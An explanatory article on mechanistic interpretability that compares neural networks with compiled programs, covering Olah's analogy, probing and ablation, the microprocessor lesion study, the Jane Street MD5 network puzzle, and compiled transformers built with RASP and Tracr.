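# Reverse-engineering neural networks: the comparison with compiled programs and program state

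## What reverse-engineering a neural network means

In mechanistic interpretability, a branch of artificial intelligence research, researchers try to explain how a trained neural network turns its input into its output by working out what its parts do. A neural network is one long calculation. Its designers choose the form, and an automatic training procedure adjusts the numbers in it, often hundreds of billions in a large language model, until the outputs are good. A person can't tell how the network works just by looking at these numbers.

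Software engineers face a similar problem when they have a working program but not its source code. They call working out what such a program does reverse engineering, and interpretability researchers have borrowed the term and much of the related vocabulary. In the comparison, a network's trained numbers correspond to a compiled program, and the values it computes on a given input correspond to the contents of the program's memory. How well the comparison holds matters because engineers do eventually make sense of large compiled programs. If networks resemble programs in the ways that make this possible, there is some reason to expect that people can come to understand networks too.

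### From source code to binary and back

Programmers write source code in a language such as C, with named variables, comments, loops and conditions. A processor cannot run source code directly, so a program called a compiler first translates it into a binary, a long series of elementary instructions such as fetching the number at a memory address, adding, comparing, or jumping to another instruction. For example, a line of source code could set the variable `adult` to 1 if the variable `age` is at least 18. The compiled version might compare the number at one address with 18, skip the next instruction if that number is smaller, and write a 1 at another address. The names "age" and "adult" are gone because the processor doesn't need them to run the program.

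*A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) covered 405 studies of attempts to translate compiled programs back into source code. Comments and much of the information about types (whether a stretch of memory holds a number, a letter or a date) also rarely survive compilation. Compilers turn loops and conditions into jumps. They also rearrange programs for speed, for instance by pasting the body of one function into another, which makes the result even harder to match to the source.

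A disassembler turns the raw bits into a readable list of instructions. A decompiler then produces something like C from them, though never quite the code that the developers wrote, according to *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types* (2021). One reason is that several source texts can compile to the same instructions, so a decompiler cannot tell which was the original, as *DIRE* (2019) explains. The practical aim is only a readable program that behaves like the original, according to *SoK* (2026), an evaluation of language models as decompilers.

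To get there, an engineer has to decide which stretches of memory form a single variable, what that variable represents, and what the instructions do to it. The engineer can read the code without running it, which is static analysis, or observe it as it runs, which is dynamic analysis. *Static and dynamic analysis* (Ernst, 2003) describes the trade-off between the two. Static analysis covers every possible run, but because nobody can track every state a program might enter, it uses a simplified model of those states and often reaches a weaker conclusion. For example, it may show only that a function never returns a negative number, when the function actually returns the absolute value of its input. Dynamic analysis gives exact values for the runs the engineer observed, but those values may not hold for other runs, especially if the test inputs were badly chosen.

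Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019), in *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, asked 16 practitioners to re-enact a recent job. The practitioners typically began with an overview of the program, then scanned the parts that looked promising, and finally ran focused experiments. They did most of their reading in the first two phases and ran the program mostly in the last. For example, an engineer who spots a call to `strcpy`, a C function that copies text without checking its length, might suspect a security hole and then check whether a user's input can reach that call. Sixteen interviews are too few to establish how common this order of work is, but it is a useful contrast with what interpretability researchers do.

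### A neuron as an instruction

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron. It takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Consider a neuron with two inputs that computes

ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1).

If both inputs are 0, the sum is −1 and the output is 0. If only one is 1, the sum and the output are both 0. The neuron outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes logical AND when each input is either 0 or 1.

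The numbers 1, 1 and −1 stay the same from run to run. They are the neuron's parameters, which interpretability researchers loosely call weights, and they function like an instruction in a program. If the −1 were changed to 0, the neuron would carry out a different instruction, closer to OR, because its output would be positive whenever at least one input is 1. The output, which researchers call an activation, exists only while the network processes a particular input. It is comparable to a number that a program holds temporarily in memory.

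Most language models are transformers, which have more parts than this. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, meaning a list of numbers, for each position in the text. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back in, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. With h for the vector that enters a layer at some position, the layer does two things in turn:

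h′ = h + (output of the attention heads), then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, contains the neurons and treats each position separately. Attention heads carry information from one position to another. For position i, a head computes a set of shares A(i,j) that say how much to take from each position j, and then adds

W_O · W_V · Σ_j A(i,j) · x_j

to the residual stream at i, where x_j is the vector at position j and W_O and W_V are matrices of weights. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that this separates two matters: the shares settle where information comes from, and the two matrices settle what the head copies. Since layers only ever add to the stream, its value at any depth is the original token's vector plus everything that earlier components put there. A researcher can therefore ask what one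 component contributed.

### How the comparison arose

Researchers were extracting programs from neural networks well before the term "mechanistic interpretability" was in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this work back to the 1990s, when researchers turned recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, into finite-state automata, a very simple kind of program.

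The present vocabulary is more recent, and Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, credit it to Chris Olah. He had compared networks to code in a 2015 essay on functional programming, and he coined "mechanistic interpretability" for a series of articles by OpenAI researchers that began in March 2020. Olah wanted to distinguish the work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected an image classifier's answer but don't explain the steps in between. The first article in the series, *Zoom In* (2020), introduced the circuit, which is a set of features, such as a curve detector, together with the weights that connect them. In *Visualizing Weights*, a later article in the series, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) likened weights to compiled assembly instructions and neurons to registers or variables. By the end of that year Elhage and colleagues, by then at Anthropic,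 had explicitly defined the field for the first time as an attempt to reverse engineer a transformer's computations, much as a programmer might turn "complicated binaries into human-readable source code".

Meanwhile, researchers in language processing had been looking inside networks since about 2016, using many of the same methods, and some resented newcomers who did not cite them. Saphra and Wiegreffe find that the term now has four meanings, ranging from the search for causal mechanisms to anything in the field. The comparison with software requires the first meaning, because explaining a program means identifying the steps that produce its result.

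### Olah's table

The fullest statement of the comparison is Olah's informal note from June 2022, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, which sets programs and networks side by side. The last column here adds the AND neuron as an example.

| Ordinary program | Neural network | The AND neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability | Finding out that it computes AND |
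| Program binary | Network parameters | The numbers 1, 1 and −1 |
| Processor, virtual machine or interpreter | Network architecture | The rule "multiply, add, apply ReLU" |
| Program state or memory | Activations of a layer | The values of the inputs and output in one run |
| Variable or memory location | Neuron or feature direction | The output, read as "both inputs are 1" |

The first row pairs reverse-engineering a compiled program with reverse-engineering a neural network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides both into the same steps: take the object apart, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. If the proposal fails, the process starts again.

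The second row pairs a network's weights with a program's binary. A single weight can't be understood on its own, just as the statement y = x + 5 can't be understood without knowing what x and y are. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah gave the example of a car-detecting neuron in an image classifier. Its weights make sense once we know that they connect it to neurons that detect windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part.

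The architecture, in the third row, executes the weights. The same architecture can translate or play chess depending on its weights, just as one processor can run many binaries. The comparison is inexact because a processor can jump to another instruction depending on a value it has just computed, while a standard transformer goes through the same layers in the same order for every token. Anything like a condition has to be expressed by whether an activation is zero.

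The fourth row compares activations with memory, and the comparison suits the residual stream fairly well. Information that one layer adds stays in the stream until another layer removes it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads mainly remove information that earlier layers added.

The last row of the table needs the most care. A feature is a property that the network represents, such as "this is a car", and the table allows it to occupy either a single neuron or a direction, meaning a fixed combination of many neurons. Olah argues that we should expect single neurons at least sometimes. Processors operate on whole bytes, so programmers and compilers tend to keep one thing in one byte. Similarly, ReLU operates on each neuron separately, which may make training more likely to keep one feature in one neuron. The residual stream has no such operation. If we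 rotated all its vectors and adjusted the weights to match, the network would compute the same outputs with different numbers in every slot, so there is no particular reason to treat a single slot as a variable.

### The argument from dimensionality

Olah's argument for looking inside a network starts from the number of possible inputs. This number grows exponentially with the size of the input, so nobody can learn what a network does by trying them all. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying toy networks with very few inputs, or by studying behaviour close to a single input, as saliency maps do. Olah once favoured a third approach, considering only realistic inputs, but gave it up because realistic images also vary in a great many independent ways. For example, any object might enter the picture from any side.

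Reverse engineers face the same explosion and avoid it by reading the code, a finite text that determines the program's behaviour on every input. The same approach works for a larger version of the AND neuron, with 100 inputs, each with weight 1, and a constant of −99. A table of its behaviour on zeros and ones would need 2^100 rows, about 1.3 × 10^30, but the neuron has only 101 parameters, and anyone who understands them knows the output in every row.

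Weights are hard to understand because they describe how some activations affect others, so a reader must know what the activations mean. The activations of even one layer form a space too large to explore point by point. A program's memory has the same problem, but an engineer can divide it into variables and think about them one at a time. Olah concludes that activations must also be divided into parts that can be understood separately, and that finding these parts is arguably the central task of the field. Tidy modules would help too, but they are less essential. A program written as one giant function is hard to follow, but Olah would find it "terrifying" if a program's memory did not divide into coherent variables.

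This is a persuasive account of what understanding a large network would require, but it is not evidence that networks meet the requirement. Olah also allows for exceptions. Some transformers with attention heads but no MLPs are close enough to linear that one can describe their operations in terms of inputs and outputs, without intermediate variables.

### Where the comparison strains

Programmers turn a plan into source code, which is then compiled into a binary. Training produces a network's weights directly from a training objective, and in Olah's words "there was never anything like source code in the middle". A decompiler works on something that began as readable text, so a readable text with the same behaviour must exist, but nobody can say in advance that one exists for a network. A network trained in the ordinary way also has no original against which to check the result. Of the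 116 decompilation methods based on machine learning that Shimane and colleagues examined, 89 rested their claims on comparing the output with a known reference.

Activations are also continuous. The AND neuron computes AND on zeros and ones, but its inputs can take other values. Inputs of 0.9 and 0.9 give 0.8, which one might read as "mostly true". Inputs of 2 and 0 give exactly 1, the output that was supposed to mean both inputs are on. Whether AND is a fair description depends on which values reach the neuron in use, and this cannot be determined from that neuron's weights.

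Programmers keep memory layouts simple partly because they have to read their own code. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors, whether or not people can read the result, so a tangled arrangement that reduces errors works as well as a neat one. Therefore only the hardware part of Olah's argument about bytes applies to neural networks.

Networks are easier to study than commercial software in that nobody has deliberately obfuscated them, and a researcher with the weights can record or alter any activation exactly. Olah still guessed that any interesting network would be harder to reverse engineer than the Linux kernel, though he said he knew little about reverse engineering ordinary software.

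### Probes, ablation and patching

Reading a neural network's weights is the equivalent of static analysis. Most research is closer to dynamic analysis. Sharkey and colleagues observe that the field has concentrated on activations and paid little attention to how the weights compute them. This roughly reverses the order in which Votipka's engineers worked. It also has the weakness that Ernst described, because the results may hold only for the inputs that the researcher chose to run.

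A probe is a simple model that a researcher trains to read some quantity from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare a probe to a device that works out, from the ripples on a pond, which block letters somebody threw in. The device's success doesn't mean that the pond represents the word. Similarly, a probe that predicts x1 is 1 when the AND neuron's output is positive, and 0 otherwise, will be right on three of the four possible inputs, although the neuron computes something other than x1.

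In ablation, the researcher removes a component's contribution during a run, or replaces it with a constant such as its average, and checks whether the result changes. Setting the AND neuron's output to 0 changes the answer only when both inputs are 1, so a researcher who tested just the other three input combinations would conclude that the neuron does nothing.

In activation patching, the researcher runs the network on one input, saves an activation, and inserts it into a run on a different input. If the researcher saves the neuron's output for the inputs 1 and 1 and inserts it while the network processes 1 and 0, the result flips from 0 to 1. With language models, the two inputs are often sentences that differ by one word, so the researcher can test whether a component carries that difference.

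Researchers then ask how faithful an explanation is, meaning how closely it reproduces what the network does. A common test for a circuit is to ablate everything outside it and see whether the circuit alone performs the task about as well as the whole network.

### Five assumptions

Barez and colleagues say that the field's core hypotheses, including the idea that directions in activation space represent concepts, have not yet been rigorously proven. The comparison with software rests on five assumptions, and experiments can provide evidence about each of them.

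1. Activations divide into variables that one can understand separately. Olah's argument depends on this most directly. The obvious candidates have disappointed: Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that neurons, attention heads and whole layers are all poor units. Many neurons are polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things, and a leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons.

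2. A part keeps its job from one input to the next. An instruction to add two numbers adds them whatever they are. Sharkey and colleagues trace interpretability's version of this to a hypothesis about learning in general, that networks cope with new inputs because they reuse the same computation on many of them. Even in software it holds better for instructions than for storage, since compilers routinely use one register for several variables in turn.

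3. There is a description much shorter than the network. The weights are already a complete and finite description, but Millière and Buckner argue that writing a language model out as one enormous mathematical function would explain nothing about its behaviour in a given situation. Olah's argument promises a finite text, which is less than a short one, and Olah warns against expecting simple answers. How much shorter a description must be before it helps anyone is unclear.

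4. One description is the right one. On zeros and ones, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) gives the same results as the product of x1 and x2, and the same as the smaller of the two. With both inputs at 0.5 the three give 0, 0.25 and 0.5. Someone who has seen only zeros and ones cannot choose among them. Decompilers live with this kind of ambiguity because any program that behaves like the original will do. An interpretability researcher who says that a network runs one algorithm rather than another is claiming more, and needs some condition for when a system counts as running an algorithm at all.

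5. Interventions can reveal that description. The reasoning comes from a philosophical account of causation that Millière and Buckner set out: one thing directly causes another if some change to the first would change the second while everything else stays fixed. In a network a researcher can make such changes at will. But an experiment may find one route to the answer and miss others that Barez and colleagues warn may be operating alongside it, and an ablation can also force the network into a state that it never enters by itself. The plainest way to find out how much this matters is to run the same kinds of experiment on a system whose program people already know.

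## Two machines whose programs are known: a microprocessor and a hash function

Neuroscientists study brains with methods much like ablation and probing, and they too have no known answer to check their results against. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a computer chip, whose workings are in the textbooks. Brown (2014) had already described a similar thought experiment in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*. In it, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers with hammer damage, picks out the ones with a faulty display, and finds that the damage overlaps at the video card. The neuropsychologist correctly concludes that the display needs the video card, but still doesn't know how a computer works.

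### A chip running three video games

The chip was the MOS 6502. It and its near-twin, the 6507, ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an early Atari games console. A project called Visual6502 had dissolved the chip's packaging, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out the connections between 3,510 of its transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. Jonas and Kording used this wiring diagram to simulate the chip, which let them record the state of every transistor at every moment and break any of them. They simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play, so they only saw the games starting up.

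Jonas and Kording also described what a good explanation would look like. The 6502 repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers (small stores inside the chip) and keeping the result. The part that adds bytes consists of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, each with a few transistors. Many engineering students learn all this, so Jonas and Kording could easily judge how close each method came to this explanation.

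They broke each transistor in turn by fixing it in the "on" position, then checked whether each game still got as far as drawing its first frame. All three games failed for 1,560 of the transistors, two games failed for 200, and just one game failed for 186. The other 1,565 made no difference. (These published counts add up to 3,511, so there is a slip of one somewhere.)

Jonas and Kording call this kind of finding "grossly misleading". It could lead someone who knew nothing about chips to conclude that some of the 186 are Donkey Kong transistors and others are Space Invaders transistors. In fact, each transistor belongs to something simple and general, such as an adder, and the results would probably not carry over to other games. Suppose Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games to use a certain instruction before its first frame. A transistor needed only for that instruction would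 look like a Donkey Kong transistor until somebody tried a fourth game that also uses the instruction.

Olah's table pairs a processor with a network's architecture rather than its weights, which makes the mistake easier to see. The differences between Donkey Kong and Pitfall are in the games' code, which Jonas and Kording did not change. Breaking a transistor is therefore more like damaging the hardware that multiplies and adds for a neural network than like ablating one of its neurons. A neuron gets its weights from training, so it could in principle be specific to one behaviour in a way that a transistor in a general-purpose chip can't. But in both cases, knowing that a behaviour depends on a part isn't enough to know what the part does.

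### What the recordings showed

The other methods involved only watching the chip. Neuroscientists often plot how a neuron's firing rate changes with something the animal sees, and call the result a tuning curve. Jonas and Kording treated each transistor's switch from off to on as a firing, and plotted its firing rate against the brightness of the most recent pixel on the screen. A few transistors had strong, tidy tuning curves, but none of the five shown in the paper is directly involved in setting the brightness. Their tuning probably reflects differences between stages of the game.

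Correlations were no more helpful. Most pairs in a sample of 64 transistors were almost uncorrelated, as they would be if the transistors worked independently, but a model that assumed independence was badly wrong about how often many of them switched together. Jonas and Kording also tested whether past activity in one region of the chip helped to predict later activity in another, a method called Granger causality. It correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, the register that holds the results of arithmetic. But it missed the reverse influence in Pitfall, and in Donkey Kong it linked two parts of the instruction decoder that work independently.

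Finally, they used dimensionality reduction, which describes many signals as mixtures of a few. They reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors during Space Invaders to six components, a number they picked by hand because it gave the most interpretable results. They compared these components with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One component closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These are real variables in the chip, and finding similar ones in a language model with a probe would probably count as a success. But a list of such variables doesn't show the cycle by which the chip fetches and carries out instructions.

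Interpretability researchers often point out that they have much better access to the systems they study than neuroscientists do. Olah's *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) begins by noting that researchers can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as they like. Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, argues that networks should be comparatively easy to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. The simulated 6502 has all of these advantages and only a few thousand parts, yet the methods applied to it still fell well short.

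### Is a chip a fair test?

Jonas and Kording called their own use of the methods naive and suggested improvements, rather than concluding that chips or brains are impossible to understand. Breaking transistors would be more informative if the experimenter also controlled the code, for example by making the chip repeat the same sum. If they had known that a processor contains adders, they could have looked for them.

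A neuroscientist's essay, *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, objects to the choice of a chip. Engineers design computers in layers and hide the details of each layer from the others, so that the same game can run on different hardware. As a result, a transistor's activity has little to do with what is on the screen. Brains and trained networks don't develop this way. Training adjusts all the weights together, a little at a time, based on the whole network's performance, and nobody can swap out one part while keeping its interface the same. This would explain why researchers who study brains and language models keep finding units that track recognisable things, such as particular faces.

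This is a good reason not to assume that results from the 6502 carry over to neural networks. It is a weaker defence of the methods, because much of the evidence that networks are more readable came from those same methods, and tuning curves looked convincing on the chip too. Better evidence comes from cases where researchers change a unit and correctly predict how the network will behave. The essay mentions some of these, but its author thinks nobody can yet explain a brain or a language model as thoroughly as an engineer can explain how turning a key starts a car.

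Another reply concerns the interventions. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, repeated the lesion experiment on a very small network that plays Space Invaders. The network scored 337 on average, against 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a person. Neuron 0 has 11 connections, including one to itself. Silencing the whole neuron barely affected the score, but cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than any other single lesion. A plausible explanation is that the neuron sends misleading signals when it can't regulate itself, and that this is worse than sending nothing.

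Single lesions can also miss a part that has a backup. Suppose a network needs only one of two parts, A or B, to work perfectly. Removing either one alone does nothing, so both look useless. Fakhar and Hilgetag instead used the Shapley value from game theory. A part's Shapley value is the average amount it improves the network's score when it is added, taken over every possible order of adding the parts to an empty network. In the example, A raises the score from 0 to 1 if it is added before B and adds nothing if it is added after B, so its Shapley value is 1/2. B's value is also 1/2, and the two values add up to the full score.

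With N parts there are 2^N combinations, so Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 random orders. Neuron 0 was then the most important neuron in the network, and they traced most of its importance to its connection to itself. This method improves on breaking one part at a time, but a Shapley value only measures how much a part contributes to the score. A complete set of Shapley values for the 6502 might identify the most important transistors without revealing that some of them make up an adder.

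Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, agrees that neuroscientists should test their methods, but would rather test them on trained networks, which resemble brains more closely than a chip does. Lindsay also sees an advantage in not knowing how the networks work, because researchers who know the right answer can steer towards it without noticing and then credit the method. Lindsay proposes forming a hypothesis about the network, working out what it predicts for a new experiment, and running the experiment. This is a sensible check, but two different hypotheses may predict the same results for every experiment that anyone thinks to run, whereas researchers who already know how the system works can tell which hypothesis is right.

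### A network built by hand

The second machine is a neural network that staff at Jane Street, a trading firm, built out of logic gates rather than trained. It computes the MD5 hash of its input and compares the result with a stored value. In February 2025 Jane Street published the network with all its weights and invited people to work out what it did. The network reads up to 55 characters of text and outputs 0 for almost everything, including the puzzle's example, "vegetable dog". *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), an independent write-up, counts 2,721 layers of weights.

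MD5 is a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, in this case 16 bytes long. Rivest (1992), in *The MD5 Message-Digest Algorithm*, set out the procedure. It keeps four 32-bit numbers, a, b, c and d, and updates one of them at each of 64 steps. In the first 16 steps, the update has the form

a ← b + ((a + F(b, c, d) + X + T) rotated left by s bits),

where X is a piece of the text, T and s are fixed numbers for that step, and the additions wrap around at 2^32. F is a conditional: wherever b has a 1 it takes the bit from c, and wherever b has a 0 it takes the bit from d. Each step is easy to calculate. Going backwards is another matter, and Rivest conjectured that finding a text with a given fingerprint would take about 2^128 operations.

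Jane Street later described how one person solved the puzzle, a university student called Alex in the account. Alex began by reading the last two layers and saw that all the weights were whole numbers, which ordinary training would not produce. The second-to-last layer has 48 neurons, in three groups of 16. For each byte v of some 16-byte result, and a fixed number x, the two layers together compute

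ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2 ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1).

| Value of v | ReLU(v − x − 1) | −2 ReLU(v − x) | ReLU(v − x + 1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x − 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x + 1 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

If v is smaller still, all three terms stay at 0. If v exceeds x by a larger whole number n, the terms are n − 1, −2n and n + 1, which cancel. The expression is 1 when v equals x and 0 for any other whole number. The last neuron adds up the results for the 16 bytes and subtracts 15, so its output is positive only if all 16 match. This is an equality test, and Alex found it by reading the weights alone. It works only because the network handles only whole numbers. If v were x + 0.5, the expression would be 0.5, and it would no longer be clear that it tests for equality.

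### From two million nodes to a guess

Alex then spent hours tracing connections by hand to find out how the other layers produced those 16 bytes, but found nothing recognisable. One reason is that even addition is very spread out in this network. Jane Street needed about 20 layers to add two numbers, which a processor can do with a single instruction.

Alex then tried to get the answer without understanding the middle of the network. A ReLU can be written as a set of linear equations and inequalities with one extra yes-or-no variable for whether its input is negative, so the whole network can be written as a problem for a constraint solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy many conditions at once. The solver ran for a long time without finishing.

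So Alex simplified the network. In about 1,500 of the layers, 80% of the nodes (Alex's term for individual neurons) just passed a number along, so Alex merged each of these with the node before it. Alex also merged nodes that had identical inputs and removed ReLUs that would never receive a negative number. Compilers simplify ordinary programs in similar ways. These steps cut the network from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver still didn't finish.

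Next, Alex worked out the smallest and largest value that each node could have. Many nodes could only be 0 or 1, so it became practical to describe the whole network with 200,000 true-or-false variables and give it to a SAT solver, a program that specialises in such problems. After a day the solver had reduced the variables to 20,000, and then it stalled. This is unsurprising in hindsight because, according to *Inverting Cryptographic Hash Functions via Cube-and-Conquer* (2022), solvers had inverted MD5 only in a version cut from 64 steps to 28, and inverting the full version was still unrealistic.

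Alex made progress again by considering what the puzzle's designers intended. They must have meant it to be solvable, but apparently not by search, which suggested a function that is hard to reverse. Hash functions are the standard example. The layer widths also followed a pattern that repeated exactly 32 times, and according to ChatGPT, common hash functions use 32 blocks of computation. This was a weak clue, since Rivest's specification of the hash function MD5 has 64 steps in four rounds of 16. To test the guess, Alex gave the network some text, calculated several well-known hashes of it with ordinary software, and found that only the MD5 hash matched the numbers arriving at the second-to-last layer.

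### What the name of the algorithm was good for

Once Alex knew that the network computed MD5, Alex could interpret the middle layers. Alex had Google's Gemini write an ordinary MD5 program, recorded each variable's values as the program hashed a given text, and searched the network for neurons with the same values. Some groups of neurons matched the bits of a variable exactly, and others held intermediate results.

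Alex did this because the network's output was not the correct MD5 hash for texts longer than 32 characters. With the neurons labelled, Alex could follow a long text through the network and find where it departed from the algorithm. The problem was in the first seven layers, which compute the length of the text in bits. MD5 needs this length as a series of bytes, and a byte can't hold a number above 255. A text of 48 characters has 384 bits, so the correct bytes are 128, 1, 0, 0 (128 + 1 × 256 = 384). The network had 384, 0, 0, 0, which was possible because a neuron can hold a number above 255.

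Alex spent two days on the fault, hoping it would lead to the solution, and worked out a modified version of MD5 that gave the same results as the network. Then Jane Street explained that the fault was an accident. The company had written the program but had not known exactly what its network computed. The episode also illustrates the weakness that Ernst described in dynamic analysis. Anyone who had tested only short texts would have wrongly concluded, from seemingly excellent evidence, that the network always computes MD5.

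Jonas and Kording had said that they could have searched the chip for adders if they had known to expect them. Alex searched for MD5 variables in the same way, and succeeded after hours of tracing by hand had failed. The search required an exact description of the algorithm, which Alex had only because the puzzle's designers had chosen a famous public standard. A network trained in the ordinary way may not match any published description, although transformers that researchers compile from known programs come with one. Jane Street also wrote about a successful attempt, and its account doesn't include how many people guessed wrongly or never thought of a hash.

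Even with nearly every neuron explained, Alex couldn't work backwards from the stored fingerprint to the text that produces it. Finding the text took guesswork. The designers had left hints that it was two lowercase English words separated by a space. A list of 10,000 words gives only 100 million such pairs, compared with the roughly 3.4 × 10^38 operations in Rivest's estimate. Alex had tried a list of that size earlier without success, and a longer list produced the answer. According to the independent write-up, it is "bitter lesson", after a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. The code in that write-up finds it in about a second using only the last two layers. However, the code starts with phrases from Sutton's essay, so its author presumably knew what to look for, which is the sort of hindsight Lindsay warns about.

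This limits how far Olah's argument for reading weights applies. Someone who understands the 101 parameters of the large AND neuron can work out its output for any input and can immediately identify the input that turns it on. With the MD5 network, working out the output is still easy, but finding the input that turns it on is practically impossible without already knowing something about that input. A researcher may therefore understand exactly how a network works and still be unable to find which inputs trigger some rare behaviour.

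## Compiling programs into transformers and recovering them

Alex could label the neurons in Jane Street's network because MD5 has a published description to compare them with. Researchers can create a similar reference for a transformer by writing a program and compiling it into weights. They can then check whether their methods recover the program. They have also begun trying to recover programs from the weights of ordinarily trained transformers.

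### RASP, a programming language for transformers

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Every variable in RASP is a list with one value for each position in the text. The two built-in variables are `tokens`, which holds the text, and `indices`, which numbers the positions from 0.

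The programmer makes new variables in two ways. Elementwise operations work on each position separately, as an MLP does. `select` and `aggregate` together move information between positions, as an attention head does. `select` compares every pair of positions and marks the pairs that meet some condition. `aggregate` then gives each position the average of a variable over the positions marked for it.

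The program below finds, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x.

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the text "xacx" it gives these values:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tokens` | x | a | c | x |
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions marked by `prevs` | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
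| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

At the last position, `prevs` marks all four positions. Two of them hold an x, so the average is 1/2.

A transformer can't repeat a step as many times as the input requires, so RASP has no loops that depend on the input. This makes it possible to work out how large a transformer a program needs. Each `aggregate` takes one attention head, and the head must come after whatever computes its inputs.

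Weiss and colleagues wrote programs for eight tasks, such as reversing or sorting a text, and trained ordinary transformers of the sizes the programs required. On seven of the tasks, the best transformer was more than 99.5% accurate. But its attention clearly matched the program on only one task and partly matched it on another. The sorting program needs two layers, yet transformers with one layer did about as well. They seem to have counted how often each symbol occurs, which is enough to sort a text when the alphabet is small. So a program that solves a task may not describe how a trained network solves it.

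### How Tracr turns a program into weights

RASP's inventors could determine the number of heads and layers from a program, but they didn't produce the weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduces a compiler that produces them. It compiles the program above in six steps.

1. Tracr draws the program as a graph, in which `tokens` leads to `is_x`, and `is_x` and `indices` lead to `frac_prevs`.
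2. It works out which values each variable can take. There are finitely many, because the vocabulary and the length of the text are both limited.
3. It translates each operation separately. The line for `is_x` becomes a small MLP that outputs 1 for the token x and 0 for any other. The other two lines become an attention head: `select` settles the shares that the head takes from each position, and `aggregate` settles what it copies.
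4. It assigns these pieces to layers so that each comes after the pieces it depends on.
5. It gives every variable its own slots in the residual stream, which no other variable uses in any layer, and connects the pieces to the right slots.
6. It writes all this out as ordinary weight matrices.

The compiled network has a residual stream of 14 slots. Twelve hold the input, and most of these contain 1 for one particular token or position and 0 otherwise. The last two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. When the network processes "xacx", the first MLP writes a 1 into the `is_x` slot at both x's, and the second attention layer writes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2 into the `frac_prevs` slot. The first attention layer and the last MLP do nothing and exist only because a transformer's attention layers and MLPs come in pairs.

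Some features of RASP don't carry over directly to transformers. For example, a `select` may mark no positions, but an attention head's shares always add up to 1. Tracr therefore puts a marker at the start of every text, and a head with nothing to select reads only from that marker. Lindner and colleagues point out that trained transformers sometimes do something similar.

### Known answers in unrealistic networks

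Every variable in a compiled transformer has an address, as in Olah's picture of a program's memory, and the researcher knows all the addresses. This lets the researcher test interpretability tools. For example, if a probe detects `is_x` in a layer where the network hasn't computed it yet, the probe must have computed it from the token. Lindner and colleagues compare interpretability without such tests to developing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar shape.

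Compiled transformers are too easy to read, because most of their weights are zero and each slot means one thing. A method that only listed the active slots would do well on them but would probably fail on a trained network. Lindner and colleagues therefore describe success on a compiled model as a minimum bar for a method. They tried to make the networks more realistic by training a compressed version with fewer slots, which produces some superposition, but this made the original program a less reliable description of how the network worked. For example, a compressed sorting network was almost perfectly accurate, yet it stored each token's destination as a single number, where the compiled network used a separate slot for every possible destination.

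In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) kept the known programs and trained new transformers to run them. They first assigned each step of a program to a component of the new transformer. During training, they replaced that component's activation with the one it had on another input, did the same to the matching step of the program, and adjusted the weights until the transformer gave the same output as the program.

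An earlier version of this technique allowed components without an assigned step to affect the answer. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2 and the assigned component does so correctly, but two other components add x and then subtract it. Patching the assigned component always gives the right result, but patching just one of the other two changes the answer, even though neither corresponds to a step in the program. Gupta and colleagues fixed this by also patching the unassigned components and penalising any change in the output.

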